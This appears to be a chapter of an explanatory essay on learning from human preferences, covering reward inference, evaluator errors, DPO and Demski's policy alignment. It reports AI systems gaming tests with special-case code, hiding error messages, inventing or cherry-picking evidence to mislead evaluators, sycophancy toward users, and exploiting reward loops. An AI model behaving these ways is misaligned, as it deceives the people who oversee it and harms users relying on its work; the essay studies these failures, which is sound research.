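Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is compatible with the developer's behaviour. Watching for longer doesn't help, because an observer can extend each explanation to cover whatever the developer does next. An AI system that tries to serve the developer could therefore do very badly. *Regret* is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy, measured by the true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some possible reward function is at least half of the worst regret any policy could have.

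Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given description, and argue that this preference makes matters worse:

1. Any explanation generates the person's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
2. The explanation "they want whatever they do" needs only the behaviour and a few extra lines, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be.
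3. A realistic explanation needs much more, because it has to describe the person's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Reversing both a person's wants and the planner that acts on them barely lengthens the description, so favouring simpler descriptions doesn't rule out even the exact opposite of what the person wants.

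The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the realistic explanation is short. The third step is also a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann make plausible but don't prove. They point out that people and cultures disagree about what counts as rational, and that people have long tried and failed to find a simple theory.

Armstrong and Mindermann respond to the problem by noting that people judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. People must therefore share assumptions that don't come from observation or from favoring simple explanations. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small set would be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

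The Bradley–Terry model assumes that errors are random and become rarer as the gap between the options grows, which rules out the developer who wants bad code and keeps failing to get it. The result therefore shows that preference training depends on an assumption that comparisons can't test and that is wrong for systematic errors, not that the training is hopeless. If InstructGPT's labellers favoured hedging because of their guidelines, a reward model could not have distinguished that from a real wish for hedged answers, and more comparisons from the same labellers would only have made its estimate more confident.

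### Judging the outcome or the decision

What the evaluator is judging also matters. The 2017 method assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues (2022) thought this was a poor description of how people choose. They imagine two clips. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because nothing bad has happened yet, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

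Their alternative is that people judge how good the decisions were. For a task without chance events, they measure this by the regret of a clip:

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{reward in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V$ is the most reward anyone could still collect from a given point. Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and the goal is ten steps away, so $V(\text{start})$ is −10. A clip of two steps towards the goal has a total reward of −2 and leaves eight steps to go, so its regret is 0. A clip of two steps in the wrong direction also has a total reward of −2 but leaves twelve steps to go, so its regret is 4. Because the total rewards are the same, only the regret explains why someone would prefer the first clip.

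To test this, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid, with rewards in dollars, and then asked them to compare short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret formula predicted these preferences better than total reward did. The reported scores convert to a typical probability of 57 percent for the choices people made under the regret formula, compared with 54 percent under total reward and 50 percent for guessing.

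That is a modest improvement, and neither formula predicts individual choices well. With enough comparisons, both led to nearly optimal policies in the delivery game, but the regret formula needed fewer. The regret formula assumes that evaluators can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when the agent knows more about the task than they do.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why a method built on total reward works so well even if people judge decisions. A reward model trained on such judgements learns to score each action relative to the best one available. The best action always scores zero, and anything else scores below zero. No sequence of actions can total more than zero, so a policy that maximises the total takes the best action every time.

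This holds only if the scores are exact. A real reward model has errors and may give a slightly positive score to the best action in some situations. If those situations form a loop, the policy can keep repeating it to collect points and never finish the task. Knox and colleagues found that the damage depends on the largest total score along any such loop.

### The virtual dog

People can create these loops themselves. Ho, Littman and colleagues (*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, 2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without going into the garden. Each dog took one step, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild electric shock, through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats. The researchers scored the responses from −1 to +1.

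The researchers then added up the responses along a six-step loop that brought the dog back to where it started. For 36 of the 39 participants the total was positive, with an average of +1.20. A dog that only wanted as much reward as possible would therefore have done best to keep repeating the loop and never enter the house. When asked, 92 percent said a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all, so the participants didn't overlook this because they thought dogs were short-sighted.

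In a second experiment, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days. They gave smaller rewards as the dog improved, but 24 of them still gave it a positive total reward for walking the loop on the last day. The dog's moves were fixed in advance in both experiments, so the participants never saw a dog exploit the rewards. A follow-up paper, *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019), reports the same strong tendency in further experiments where people taught learning algorithms that responded to the feedback.

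Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards to communicate. A person gives a biscuit to say "that was the right step", and a learner that understands it this way will find the house. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm would miss the intent in this feedback because it treats the biscuit as something to collect. The boat race had the same problem, except that here ordinary people produced the faulty reward by responding sensibly to each step.

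The study shows that developers can't assume their algorithm interprets feedback correctly. It doesn't directly show that comparisons create loops, because it involved handing out treats rather than comparing clips.

### Treating means as ends

An evaluator might also judge how promising a situation has become. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that can't tell the difference will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

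The problem becomes serious when the agent can repeat the means indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues build an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in an ordinary state with a reward of 0. From there it can reach a stepping stone, where each step has a reward of -1. The stepping stone leads to the real goal, which gives a large reward once and returns the agent to the ordinary state.

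Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 20, and getting from the ordinary state to the stepping stone takes 100 steps on average. A full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learned reward gives the stepping stone +1, because evaluators are pleased to see the agent there. Under this reward, the full cycle earns about 0.21 per step, while standing on the stepping stone earns 1 per step. The trained policy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst that any policy in this environment can do.

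Marklund and colleagues prove that even slightly mixing means with ends has this effect if the goal gives a large enough reward and is hard enough to revisit. They also show how ordinary preference training can produce this mixture. If evaluators compare single steps and consider where each step leads, the standard method learns how promising each state is and uses that as the reward.

This is consistent with the finding by Knox and colleagues that learning from judgements of decisions does no harm if the scores are exact, because the result depends on what the evaluator scores. An evaluator who judges decisions will mark down staying on the stepping stone every time, since it is a bad decision. One who judges how promising the situation is will give it a good mark every time, because the goal is still only one step away. In practice, evaluators probably do some of each, but it would help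 to find out.

A 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge gives some evidence of the effect outside constructed examples. The player had to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the trained policy stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for patients who wash their hands compulsively. Human therapists start by asking a patient to resist for perhaps a minute, then for longer. A system that learned to value the one-minute successes might keep producing them, since a cured patient would stop coming.

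The therapist example is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues say their exact definition of mixing means with ends is probably too strict for real settings. The problem also seems less pressing for a chatbot that gives one answer at a time than for an agent that works for hours. A coding agent, for example, could earn approval for each sensible-looking diagnosis of the invoice bug and put off the repair.

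### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

The evaluators discussed so far have seen everything, but the people who judged the robot hand's false grasp in 2017 saw only a video, which didn't show that the hand was merely between the camera and the object.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) turns this into a general theory. An evaluator makes some observations, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the behaviour with the higher expected reward under that belief. Standard preference training ignores the difference between what happened and what the evaluator saw, so it produces a policy that maximises how good its behaviour looks to the evaluator. In the paper's main example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages. If the evaluator takes a screen with no errors as a good sign, the assistant learns to hide them.

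Suppose the evaluator in the invoice example sees only the test report, which lists 14 tests passed and none failed. Suppose also that a repair is really worth 5, a special-case line is worth −3, and an honest message that the agent couldn't fix the bug is worth 1. The evaluator believes that 90 percent of passing reports come from repairs. A passing report then has an expected worth of

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times (-3) = 4.2$$

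The repair and the special-case line produce the same report, so the evaluator is equally likely to choose either. The special-case line appears to score 3.2 higher than the honest message, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the evaluator prefers it 96 percent of the time. If the same evaluator could see the code, they would prefer the special-case line only 2 percent of the time. Without the code, the honest message becomes the better choice only if the evaluator thinks that more than half of all passing reports are fakes.

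Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can exploit such an evaluator. In *deceptive inflation*, the policy makes its behaviour look better than it is, as with the special-case line. In *overjustification*, it lowers the true value of its work to make a better impression. The evaluator values a genuine repair at 4.2 when it is worth 5, so a policy could gain up to 0.8 by removing the doubt. To do so, it might attach twenty pages of logs, even if reading them wastes enough of the developer's time to lower the true value by half a point. Lang and colleagues prove that, when each situation always produces the same observations, a policy that is best by the evaluator's impressions but not truly best must show at least one of these behaviours.

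The evaluator's 90 percent might have been accurate when training began. Training then rewards the special-case line as much as the repair, so special-case lines may become common while the evaluator still expects repairs. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew the policy exactly wouldn't be fooled, though nobody evaluating a neural network is in that position.

If developers know the evaluator's beliefs, they can build them into the training to correct for what the evaluator doesn't see. Lang and colleagues report small experiments in which this improved the result. It wouldn't be enough in the invoice example, because developers would learn only that nine-tenths of the repair's worth plus one-tenth of the special-case line's worth is 4.2. Values of 5 and −3 satisfy this, but so do 3 and 15, which would make the special-case line the better option. Showing the evaluator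 the edited file would remove this ambiguity.

### Wrong answers that look right

People who are shown everything can still misjudge an answer if they don't have time to check it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after preference training by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In one task, the model answered a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Both tasks had known right answers, and participants earned more for correct judgments.

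The team trained the question-answering model using two reward models. One was based on data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two models, and the other on people's judgements of answers to the same kind of question. For programming, the team had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available.

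| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements on the same task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. With the reward built for the question-answering task, people judging the trained model were wrong more often than chance. The model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence for its answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the tests people tended to write, even when the code was partly wrong.

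Nobody intended this, which makes the study more worrying than earlier ones in which researchers deliberately trained or told a model to mislead. The result may not generalise far, because the models were small, with about seven billion parameters each, and evaluators with more time would have caught more of the errors. The programming reward was also only a stand-in for human judgement, although it agreed with the participants' verdicts almost as well as the participants agreed with each other.

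The programming result is close to a real version of the invoice example. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the reward depended on two of them. A developer who checks one invoice for 100 euros gives much the same kind of reward. A policy trained this way could pass the check without doing the task, and developers who looked only at the approval figures would think it had improved.

### Answers that people like

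Evaluators sometimes prefer an answer that doesn't serve them, even when they have seen all of it and understood it. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it *sycophantic*, or too quick to flatter users and agree with them. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged people's anger and doubts. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

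In its 2 May account of the episode, OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Such ratings record what people like at the time. OpenAI believed that this reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The usual automatic tests looked good, and users in a trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

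Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and found that they endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than other people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a model. Those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

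Participants also rated the sycophantic answers as higher in quality and were more willing to use the model that gave them again. Someone who asks for advice about a quarrel presumably wants to handle it well, and these participants could read all of the advice. A developer who trained on their ratings would still have rewarded the answers that made them less likely to reconcile.

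## Whether a policy can take the place of a reward

The methods described so far use human comparisons to train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. The third premise is that developers can leave out the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly. This would remove a network whose errors the policy can exploit. It wouldn't correct the comparisons themselves, so the policy could still learn to flatter if people preferred flattering answers.

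*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to do this for language models. The method, DPO, needs no reinforcement learning. Developers train the policy on a fixed set of comparisons, much as they would train a network to sort photographs.

### How the reward drops out

The derivation starts from the usual goal of preference training, which is a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward without moving far from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$ and answers $y$, training tries to maximise

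$$\text{average of } r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

*KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, in units called nats. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and $\beta$ is the number of reward points subtracted for each nat.

Suppose the reference policy gives the tax repair a probability of 0.2, the special-case line 0.1 and all other answers together 0.7. Training changes these to 0.6, 0.01 and 0.39. If the other answers keep their relative proportions, the trained policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.41 nats, so the penalty is 0.04 points when $\beta$ is 0.1.

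With some algebra, the objective becomes a constant minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence between $\pi$ and one particular policy. The objective is therefore highest when $\pi$ *is* that policy:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The formula multiplies the reference probability of each answer by a number that grows with the reward. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. A language model can give too many answers for anyone to compute this sum, so the formula had been of little practical use.

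Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round and solved it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so the term with $Z(x)$, which is the same for both, cancels. What remains depends only on the two policies. Now let $\pi_\theta$ be the network in training, and define

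$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where both probabilities are those of answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

The predicted probability that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l))$. DPO adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

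averaged over all the comparisons.

The loss has no explicit reward, but $\hat r$ does the same job. It is the *implicit reward*, the reward function for which the policy would be optimal. Rafailov and colleagues, whose paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", prove that writing the reward this way loses no generality, because any reward the Bradley–Terry model can use has an equivalent in this form.

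Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. The step is larger when the implicit reward wrongly ranks the rejected answer higher. Without this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

### What the numbers imply

In the example, the implicit reward of the repair is $0.1 \times \log(0.6/0.2)$, or 0.11, and that of the special-case line is $0.1 \times \log(0.01/0.1)$, or −0.23. The gap of 0.34 implies that evaluators would prefer the repair only 58 percent of the time, even though the policy is now sixty times as likely to repair the calculation as to add the special-case line.

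If evaluators choose the repair 88 percent of the time, the reward gap between the two answers is 2. To match that gap, the policy's odds would have to shift by a factor of $e^{2/0.1} = e^{20}$, about 485 million. Since the reference odds were 2 to 1, the trained policy would have to favour the repair by nearly a billion to one. Preference training is therefore very different from imitating how often people choose each answer. Evaluators choose the special-case line 12 percent of the time, but the ideal policy would practically never write it. Reinforcement learning on the same reward has the same ideal policy, though real training normally stops well short of it.

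The result depends heavily on $\beta$. With $\beta$ at 1, the same evaluators' judgments would imply odds of about 15 to 1, and with $\beta$ at 5, only 3 to 1. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in one experiment.

The implicit reward describes how a policy differs from the reference policy, at a scale the developer chose, and the mathematics doesn't support treating it as the policy's goal. One can compute an implicit reward for any policy that gives every answer some probability, however developers trained it. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method whose derivation needs no implicit reward, but the policy it produces still has one. For a fixed policy, doubling $\beta$ doubles the implicit reward. The reference policy has an implicit reward of zero for every answer, even if it consistently flatters users.

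Early results favored DPO over reinforcement learning. On summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output better than human-written summaries about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for reinforcement learning. On news articles, which neither policy had been trained on, the figures were 36 percent for DPO and 26 percent for reinforcement learning. The largest models in these experiments had six billion parameters.

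### When the two methods come apart

The derivation guarantees that both methods have the same best policy if evaluators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, the comparisons cover the answers that matter, and the network can produce any set of probabilities. In practice, none of these conditions holds fully.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) considers evaluators who always choose the same answer from a pair. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this certainty only as an infinite difference in reward between the two answers. The best policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero, so the penalty for moving away from the reference policy stops working, whatever its weight $\beta$.

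This can happen even when evaluators disagree. If evaluators prefer the repair 80 percent of the time and the dataset has three judgements of the pair, all three will favour the repair with a probability of 51 percent. With only one judgement per pair, the data always look certain.

In theory, a reward model would need infinite scores too. In practice, developers restrain its scores during training, so it never fits the data that closely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues think this protects the policy. Their method, IPO, scores an answer by its probability of winning a comparison. That probability can't exceed one, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the odds can shift by a factor of at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

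Another problem is that DPO's loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, not on how likely either one is. Suppose training lowers the probability of the repair from 0.2 to 0.1, and that of the special-case line from 0.1 to 0.0001. The implied preference for the repair is now 65 percent, so the loss is lower than for the policy that repaired the calculation 60 percent of the time. But the total probability of all other answers, including deleting the test, has risen from 0.7 to 0.9.

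Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, produced this effect with single prompts and one-word answers. They trained a small model, OLMo-1B, to prefer "No" to "Never" when asked whether it agreed with a statement. At its lowest point during training, the probability of "No" had fallen from 0.85 to 0.01 on average, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". The model represents "No" and "Never" in similar ways, so raising the probability of one while lowering that of the other largely cancels out. The remaining change can favour a word with the opposite meaning.

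The same thing happened on a more serious task, where training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 percent. Removing the training pairs whose two answers had the most similar representations in the model prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answer.

Reinforcement learning partly protects against this because the policy produces its own answers during training, so the reward model would score "Yes" once it became common. A fixed dataset that compares only "No" and "Never" contains nothing that would lower the probability of "Yes" again.

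The network's limits can cause trouble even with unlimited, error-free data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, construct a case with three answers. In the invoice example, these could be the repair, worth 3, an honest message that the agent couldn't fix the bug, worth 2, and the special-case line, worth 1. The network has one adjustable setting, and turning it up makes the message more likely and the repair less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the message and the special-case line.

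DPO turns the setting up because, in the data, people preferred the message to the special-case line. This makes the repair, which is the best answer, less likely, and the average reward falls below its level under the reference policy. A good reward model would have learned that the repair is worth most, and reinforcement learning would have turned the setting down. Real networks have billions of settings but vastly more possible answers, so they can't adjust every answer independently either. Gopalan and colleagues conclude that the outcome can depend on which pairs people happened to compare most often.

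Some failures that researchers attribute to DPO also occur in reinforcement learning. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that DPO rewards improvement relative to the reference policy. Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the reference policy is ten times as likely to write the special-case line as the repair. If the repair's reward is higher by 2, the odds shift towards it by a factor of 7.4, but the special-case line is still about 1.4 times as likely. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO and reinforcement learning are equivalent only when the worse answer doesn't remain more likely in this way. But the formula for the best policy is the same for both methods, and they acknowledge that reinforcement learning would also favour the worse answer here. The failure seems to come from combining a bad reference policy with a strong penalty for leaving it.

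Neither reinforcement learning with a reward model nor DPO is better in general. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares them assuming unlimited data. If the policy network is too limited to represent the ideal policy but the reward model is adequate, reinforcement learning does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward model is too limited, DPO does at least as well, because it learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The second case is plausible, since InstructGPT used a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

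Shi and colleagues found a task where a reward model does much better than DPO when data is limited. The true reward depends on only a few features of an answer, and a reward model can exploit this while DPO can't. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, then ignoring constants, the error after $n$ comparisons is roughly $92/n$ for the reward model and $10{,}000/n$ for DPO. The researchers built the task to show this difference, so it doesn't indicate how large the gap is for real preferences.

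### Implicit rewards on new data

If an implicit reward can replace an explicit one, it should be about as good at judging answers it hasn't seen. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* with six language models of one to eight billion parameters. They trained each model both ways on the same comparisons with the same loss. The explicit version scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole answer, while the implicit version scores it from the probabilities of its words. The table gives the share of new pairs each version ranked correctly, where guessing would get 50 percent.

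| Trained on | Tested on | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths answers in a different form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward did badly on new wordings with the same meaning. In a simpler experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement, using four phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both the explicit and implicit rewards ranked the original phrasings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only about 2 percent of the time, far worse than guessing. Training had raised the probability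 of particular words, which can lower the probability of other words that mean the same thing.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) oversimplifies when it reports that methods with implicit rewards generally do worse at reward modelling. After training on chat, the implicit reward was ten points better on maths and code. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this to future work.

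Training a reward model first and then using it to train a policy often works better than training the policy directly on the same comparisons, even though the reward model can't contain more information than the comparisons do. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) examines several explanations and finds the most support for the idea that judging answers is easier than producing them. In this explanation, the reward model learns a fairly simple rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then has to search only among policies that do well by such a rule.

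Razin and colleagues tested whether implicit rewards are worse at telling good answers from bad because the same model must also learn to produce good answers. They used a puzzle that involves finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, which is easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward model told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the explicit model, without ever producing a correct route. So the difficulty of producing answers doesn't explain why implicit rewards are less accurate, although it may still explain why policies trained with a separate reward model often do better.

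A policy can also get better at judging answers while its own answers get worse. In *Ultra-DPO*, He, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with DPO on a public set of conversations. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, its implicit reward kept getting better at ranking new pairs of answers, but the policy's win rate against the reference rose at first and then fell. With reinforcement learning, the win rate did not fall over the range they tested, but close to the reference policy, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence.

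A developer who monitored only the implicit reward would have missed the decline. Conversely, *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) found that two existing remedies for the falling probability of preferred answers reduced the implicit reward's accuracy more than other methods did.

The review *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) attributes DPO's weakness to comparisons that cover too few of the answers the trained policy goes on to give. He et al. propose continuing to train on the human comparisons while the policy also generates new answers and scores them with its own implicit reward. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) also uses implicit rewards as a signal for reinforcement learning. Using them this way puts a reward back in the training loop, and that reward carries over any errors the policy made in learning from the comparisons.

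On this evidence, developers can train a useful policy without a separate reward model, at least if the policy stays close to a decent reference policy. If it has to move far from the reference, a reward model still seems worth training.

### Acting on the person's own beliefs

DPO omits the reward to simplify training, but Abram Demski's *Policy Alignment* (2018) gives a theoretical reason for learning what to do instead of what people value. Armstrong and Mindermann had shown that an observer can't separate a person's wants from their mistakes without further assumptions. Demski points out that a similar problem remains even if the person is perfectly rational, because different combinations of beliefs and wants can lead to the same choices.

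His example is an agent that cares only about love and seems to ignore evidence that love isn't real. The agent may be almost certain that love is real, or it may think love could well be an illusion but not care what happens if it is. It would act the same way in both cases.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker discovered the general version, which Demski calls *Jeffrey–Bolker rotation*. Suppose two developers are each deciding whether to release an update tonight. In Jeffrey's theory people assign probabilities to their own actions as well as to the consequences, so each has three possible outcomes to consider:

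| Outcome | First developer: probability | First developer: utility | Second developer: probability | Second developer: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release, and it works | 40% | 2 | 13.3% | 6 |
| Release, and it crashes | 10% | −3 | 20% | −1.5 |
| Wait | 50% | −1 | 66.7% | −0.75 |

The first developer thinks a release has a 20 percent chance of crashing and considers a crash very bad. The second thinks the chance is 60 percent, but considers a crash less bad and values success much more. Releasing has an expected utility of 1 for the first developer and 1.5 for the second, so both prefer it to waiting.

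Multiplying each of the first developer's probabilities by $1 - U/3$, where $U$ is that developer's utility for the outcome, and dividing the utility by the same factor gives the second developer's probabilities and utilities. This keeps the product of probability and utility the same in every row. It also preserves the ranking of every combination of these outcomes, so no choice between them could distinguish the two developers.

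This matters once an AI system learns the utilities and combines them with its own beliefs. Suppose the system knows that the update would crash 70 percent of the time. With the first developer's utilities, releasing is worth −1.5 and waiting −1, so the system should wait. With the second developer's utilities, releasing is worth 0.75 and waiting −0.75, so it should release. A system that has only watched these choices can't tell which set of utilities is right.

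Demski's solution is not to separate the two. He proposes that the system choose the action $a$ that the person would expect to turn out best, given the evidence $e$ the system has seen:

$$\sum_s P_{\text{person}}(s \mid \text{the system does } a \text{ on seeing } e)\; U_{\text{person}}(s)$$

Here $s$ ranges over the ways the world could turn out. Both the probability and the utility are the person's own, so it doesn't matter how much of their choices an observer would attribute to each. A system that learns values would combine the person's utilities with its own probabilities.

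The two approaches can lead to different actions when the system and the person start from very different beliefs, or *priors*. Demski imagines a plan that the system expects to go well and the humans expect to go badly, with no time to find out who is right. Suppose a coding agent could move the company's invoices to a new database tonight. Success has a value of 10 and losing the records has a value of −100. The agent puts the chance of loss at 1 percent, giving the plan an expected value of 8.9. The developer puts it at 30 percent, giving an expected value of −23. An agent that optimises the developer's values using its own beliefs would move the invoices, while Demski's agent would leave them where they are.

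He accepts that a sensible value-learning system might never let this situation arise, since people want to be involved in big decisions and the system should have learned that. But if it did arise, he thinks it would be right to leave the invoices alone.

One objection is that human beliefs are often inaccurate, so a system that defers to them discards its own better knowledge. A commenter on the post argued that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner thinks lottery tickets are a waste of money.

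Demski replies that the owner's beliefs include beliefs about the AI. If the owner thinks the AI is reliable about lottery numbers, it will buy tickets whenever it is confident, because the owner would want it to. If the owner has good reason to think it is unreliable, they won't want it to act on its confidence, and its designers shouldn't want that either. More generally, people expect to learn from evidence, so a system that acts on their beliefs would mostly act as if it had learned from the evidence. It could also run any algorithm that the person trusts more than their own judgement.

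The reply works where people's trust is roughly accurate. A developer who distrusts a reliable agent is left with the old database, and the reply doesn't protect one who trusts a bad agent. Demski also concedes that human beliefs are probably inconsistent, so the system would still have to decide which of them are real and which are errors, which brings back much of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. The system also has to use its own beliefs to estimate the person's, and its estimate may be wrong. It may even see evidence that no human could understand, and then it isn't clear what the person's beliefs would imply.

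Preference training roughly approximates this proposal when evaluators judge what a system should do. An evaluator might reject the database plan because they expect it to fail or because they would hate to lose the records, and a policy can be trained on the rejection without identifying the reason. The approximation fails when evaluators judge results they can't fully see. The evaluator who approved a report of 14 passed tests would presumably have said no if asked beforehand whether the agent should special-case the test whenever it couldn't find the bug.

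### Where the reward engineering went

People who train a language model with DPO don't have to write a formula for a good answer, the way OpenAI's researchers once wrote one for a backflip. But they still adjust the training by hand until the behaviour looks right, and many of these adjustments serve the same purpose as a term in a reward function.

The value of $\beta$ is one example. The evaluators chose the repair 88 percent of the time. Depending on $\beta$, which they know nothing about, those choices could lead to a policy that writes the special-case line a third as often as the repair, or one that almost never writes it. The choice of reference policy has a similar effect, as Yang and colleagues' example showed.

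Developers also choose which answers people compare. In *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026), the IPO objective explicitly includes the source of the rival answers. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B 90 percent of the time, C to B 60 percent of the time, and C to A 60 percent of the time. A scores best if nearly all the rival answers are B, but C scores best if nearly all of them are A, even though the evaluators' preferences are the same. Developers can also filter the comparisons afterwards, and *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) does so by the size of the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards.

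Written instructions have a similar effect. Labelling guidelines, for example, probably taught InstructGPT to hedge. When a model does the judging, its prompt also affects the result. Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare summaries from DPO with summaries from reinforcement learning. DPO won 47 percent of the time when the prompt asked which summary was better, and 54 percent when it also asked which was more concise. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries 58 percent of the time. The researchers sensibly used the second prompt for their main results because it matched human judgments better, but asking about concision is much like adding a term for brevity to a reward function.

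Companies that combine several signals, as Anthropic does with a written constitution and crowd workers' choices, also have to decide how much weight to give each. OpenAI blamed its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly on a poor balance between such signals.

Human judgement is still an improvement on a formula, but its mistakes are harder to trace. Anyone who saw the boat going in circles could find the cause in the scoring rules, but the researchers could only suspect what caused InstructGPT's hedging.

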